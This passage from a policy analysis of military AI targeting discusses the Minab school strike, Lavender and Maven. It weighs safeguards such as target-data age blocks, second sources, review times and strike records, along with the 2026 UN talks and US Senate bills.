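A war crime is much harder to prove, because it generally requires intent. According to the analysis, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic. That charge requires only that someone neglected a duty they knew or should have known about, but it applies only to people in uniform, not to civilian officials or a supplier's staff. CNN's later report of bypassed warnings strengthens the case for neglect more than the case for intent, because someone can know that a record is old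 without knowing that the building is a school.

### Limits on place, duration and target type

Limits on autonomous weapons address the false alarms that build up when software searches a large area for a long time. The RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, discussed limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use. For a weapon that searches for vehicles:

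expected false alarms = area × hours × civilian vehicles arriving per square kilometre per hour × false-alarm rate

Suppose one civilian vehicle arrives in each square kilometre every hour and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of these vehicles. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will produce two false alarms on average. One that searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes will average 0.025, or one false alarm in every 40 missions.

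In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, compares the problem to landmines, which cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to recall once laid. A time limit at least ensures that an autonomous weapon stops searching for targets.

In a working paper for UN talks in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank qualifies, but a house or a car becomes a target only because of how someone uses it, which a camera may not show. This rule would have prohibited putting propane tanks on the target list of the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

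These limits take time to plan but do not slow the attack itself. Their main drawback is that the weapon will not attack real targets outside the area or category, such as soldiers travelling in ordinary cars. The evidence for them is indirect, because Patriot's record in Iraq shows how much the presence of harmless traffic matters but not how many lives a particular limit would save. These limits also would not have protected the school in Minab, because people had chosen it as a target.

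### Blocks on targets with old data

A block prevents staff from approving a target until someone has checked it against recent evidence. It addresses the failure in Minab. American doctrine already requires current target data, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, but staff can overlook a requirement or click past a warning.

If a share c of military buildings turn civilian each year, the share of records that have become wrong after t years is:

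share of wrong records = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

Suppose that c is 0.5 per cent. Among 1,000 records, about five will be wrong after one year, 34 after seven years and 49 after ten. Blocking every record more than a year old until it is checked would focus the checks where most of the errors are. If 200 of 1,000 targets had such records and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 100 hours, or about four people working around the clock for a day. The right age limit depends on the target, and for a mobile launcher it may be a few minutes.

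The block has to depend on the date of the evidence, not the date the record was last edited, because otherwise staff could clear it by saving the file again. It also needs an emergency override, and requiring a named officer to give a written reason would make the override harder to use for convenience. Minab is strong evidence that a warning alone can fail, but a single case cannot show how well a block would work.

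### A second independent source

Checking a second source can reveal a wrong label if that source does not contain the same mistake. Suppose a system like Lavender marks 1,000 people as militants, 900 of them correctly, and officers attack only those whom a second source confirms.

| Second source | Militants confirmed | Civilians confirmed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 900 | 100 | 90% |
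| An informant who confirms 90% of militants and 20% of civilians | 810 | 20 | 98% |
| Records from the same phones, which confirm 90% of both | 810 | 90 | 90% |

The informant removes 80 of the 100 errors. The phone records remove only 10, along with 90 militants, so the list gets shorter but no more accurate.

Finding a second source can take minutes if a drone is overhead, or weeks if it means recruiting an informant. The evidence for requiring a second source is better than for most of the other safeguards, since studies of face matching found that combining independent human and machine judgements worked better than using either alone. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender label from two pieces to one.

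### Minimum review time

A minimum review time is meant to stop people from approving attacks automatically. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately.

Five seconds for each of 1,000 attacks adds up to 83 minutes, which is little time. But the benefit may be small too. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack that is obviously wrong, such as one on a marked ambulance, but it is only a quarter of the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. said he spent on each person Lavender marked.

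People in the face-matching experiment caught more errors when they had more time, but reviewers with nothing to check could just wait until a minimum review time had passed. Requiring a specific check, such as looking at a photograph from the past month, would probably be more effective than requiring a minimum number of seconds.

### Records of which strikes used AI

Nobody can tell whether AI reduces civilian harm without records. Airwars found this when it asked Central Command about the strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A useful record would include the software version, the software's recommendation and confidence, the age of the data, and what the reviewer did. Software could log most of this automatically, so keeping the record would add almost no time.

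The Pentagon can evidently link some strikes to AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He said a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. But a campaign total does not show what the software contributed to any one strike.

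With a record of each strike, researchers could compare the outcomes of strikes made with and without AI. If 20 per cent of strikes without AI harmed civilians and 10 per cent of those with AI did, about 200 strikes of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The comparison could still mislead if commanders used AI mainly for easy targets, so researchers would need to compare strikes on similar targets.

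Full public records could help an enemy learn what the software recognises. The Pentagon could avoid much of this risk by publishing totals after a delay and giving the details to Congress. Common Dreams reports that lawmakers have asked whether Maven identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person verified it. The Pentagon has not published an answer.

### Assessing harm after strikes

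After a strike, a damage assessment records whether the weapon hit the intended building. Finding out who was inside and whether the target was valid requires a separate assessment of civilian harm. Without that second assessment, nobody corrects a process that selected the wrong building.

These assessments do not delay attacks, but they need staff. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly told Admiral Cooper he understood that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one (Office of Senator Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon has closed most of its civilian-protection work. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of how the department was carrying out its plan to reduce civilian harm. Two Democratic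 lawmakers, Crow and Warren, have since asked what the department is doing to correct the deficiencies.

If one in 50 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran led to a credible report of civilian harm, there would be 260 reports. If each took one person a week to investigate, ten people would finish in six months, but one person would need five years. Such teams also work before strikes, for instance by telling planners where civilians live, so the cuts may have increased the number of reports as well as the time needed to investigate them.

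International law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Investigations have found errors, as when the US military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. There is less evidence that armed forces then change their procedures. Despite the lessons of the 1999 Belgrade bombing, a similar failure occurred 27 years later.

### International rules in late 2026

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it calls for legal reviews, testing, training against automation bias and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is voluntary, and nobody checks whether states follow it.

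UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

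Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

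The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, because the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the result. Both reactions are understandable, since the states have agreed for the first time to produce a text, but any one of them can still block it. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty would leave a large gap and would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender.

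### Proposed laws in the United States

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares the bills and finds that most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard. It also finds that none specifies how much time, information or independence a person needs to exercise that judgement.

| Sponsors | One requirement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
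| Slotkin | AI systems that use force must make no more errors than trained human operators | The result depends on which people the testers choose and how they test them |
| Schiff | Tests must include a realistic civilian presence | Civilians in a test may be easier to recognise than those in a war |
| Gillibrand | Uncertain or unusual outputs must get extra human review | A confident error might not trigger the review |
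| Coons and Reed | The Pentagon must test systems rigorously throughout their life | The bill does not necessarily specify the standard a system must meet |
| Kelly and Cotton | The Pentagon must study how AI affects the skills of its staff | A study does not itself limit any use |

The Air Force's planning experiments show the problem with Slotkin's test. Judges found only 48 per cent of the human crews' plans viable, so software that produced unworkable plans half the time would have passed. Gillibrand's rule would do little about an overconfident program like the Air Force's experimental one. But her bill also covers software that supports lethal targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), so it could apply to Maven.

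In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons and Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence act. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require that operators have a way to stop a system, but that the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed a final act by the start of December.

An expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that a law would be harder to change than the Pentagon's own rules, which the executive branch can waive or quietly revise without asking Congress. But some of the bills contain waivers too. Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in two of the bills were very strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

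The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot itself advance legislation, held the 16 September hearing at which witnesses doubted that human approval was enough. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing did little to test the military's case for these systems.

### Whether limits help adversaries

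The main objection to such limits is that an enemy who ignores them will act faster. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are developing weapons that fire without a human decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI, including in targeting (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

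The objection to requiring human approval for every attack is strongest where jamming cuts the link to an operator. The rule would make a weapon useless there, while an enemy's autonomous weapons would keep working. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this, but points out that nobody can call back a weapon there either. Limits on area, duration and target type are a partial answer because the weapon can apply them without a link.

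Any extra check before a strike may let a launcher that is about to move escape. A force that accepts the check will sometimes lose its own soldiers or civilians because of it, and supporters of limits should admit this. Many safeguards do not involve that trade-off. Logging a strike takes no time from the crew, and before a war begins, a force can check the dates of entries in a target list compiled over decades.

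Software could also do some of the checking. Another Just Security article argues that the Pentagon has neglected AI that could help it protect civilians and comply with the law. A program that searched a target list for schools would use the speed that advocates praise and give an adversary no advantage.

Errors can help an adversary too. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, and a missile that hits a decoy or a school can't be used against a real target. An enemy can also exploit a force that trusts its software by planting false data or changing how the enemy's own vehicles look. But this argument doesn't cover every case, because some errors that kill civilians do the attacker little harm.

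An enemy's violations do not release a state from its duty to verify targets or to avoid excessive civilian harm. However, they make a treaty on autonomous weapons harder to agree on. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone strike without waiting for approval, and the drone would look the same from outside. States that fear cheating therefore have reason to hesitate over a treaty. This concern applies much less to blocking old target data or investigating their own strikes, which states can do whether or not others do.
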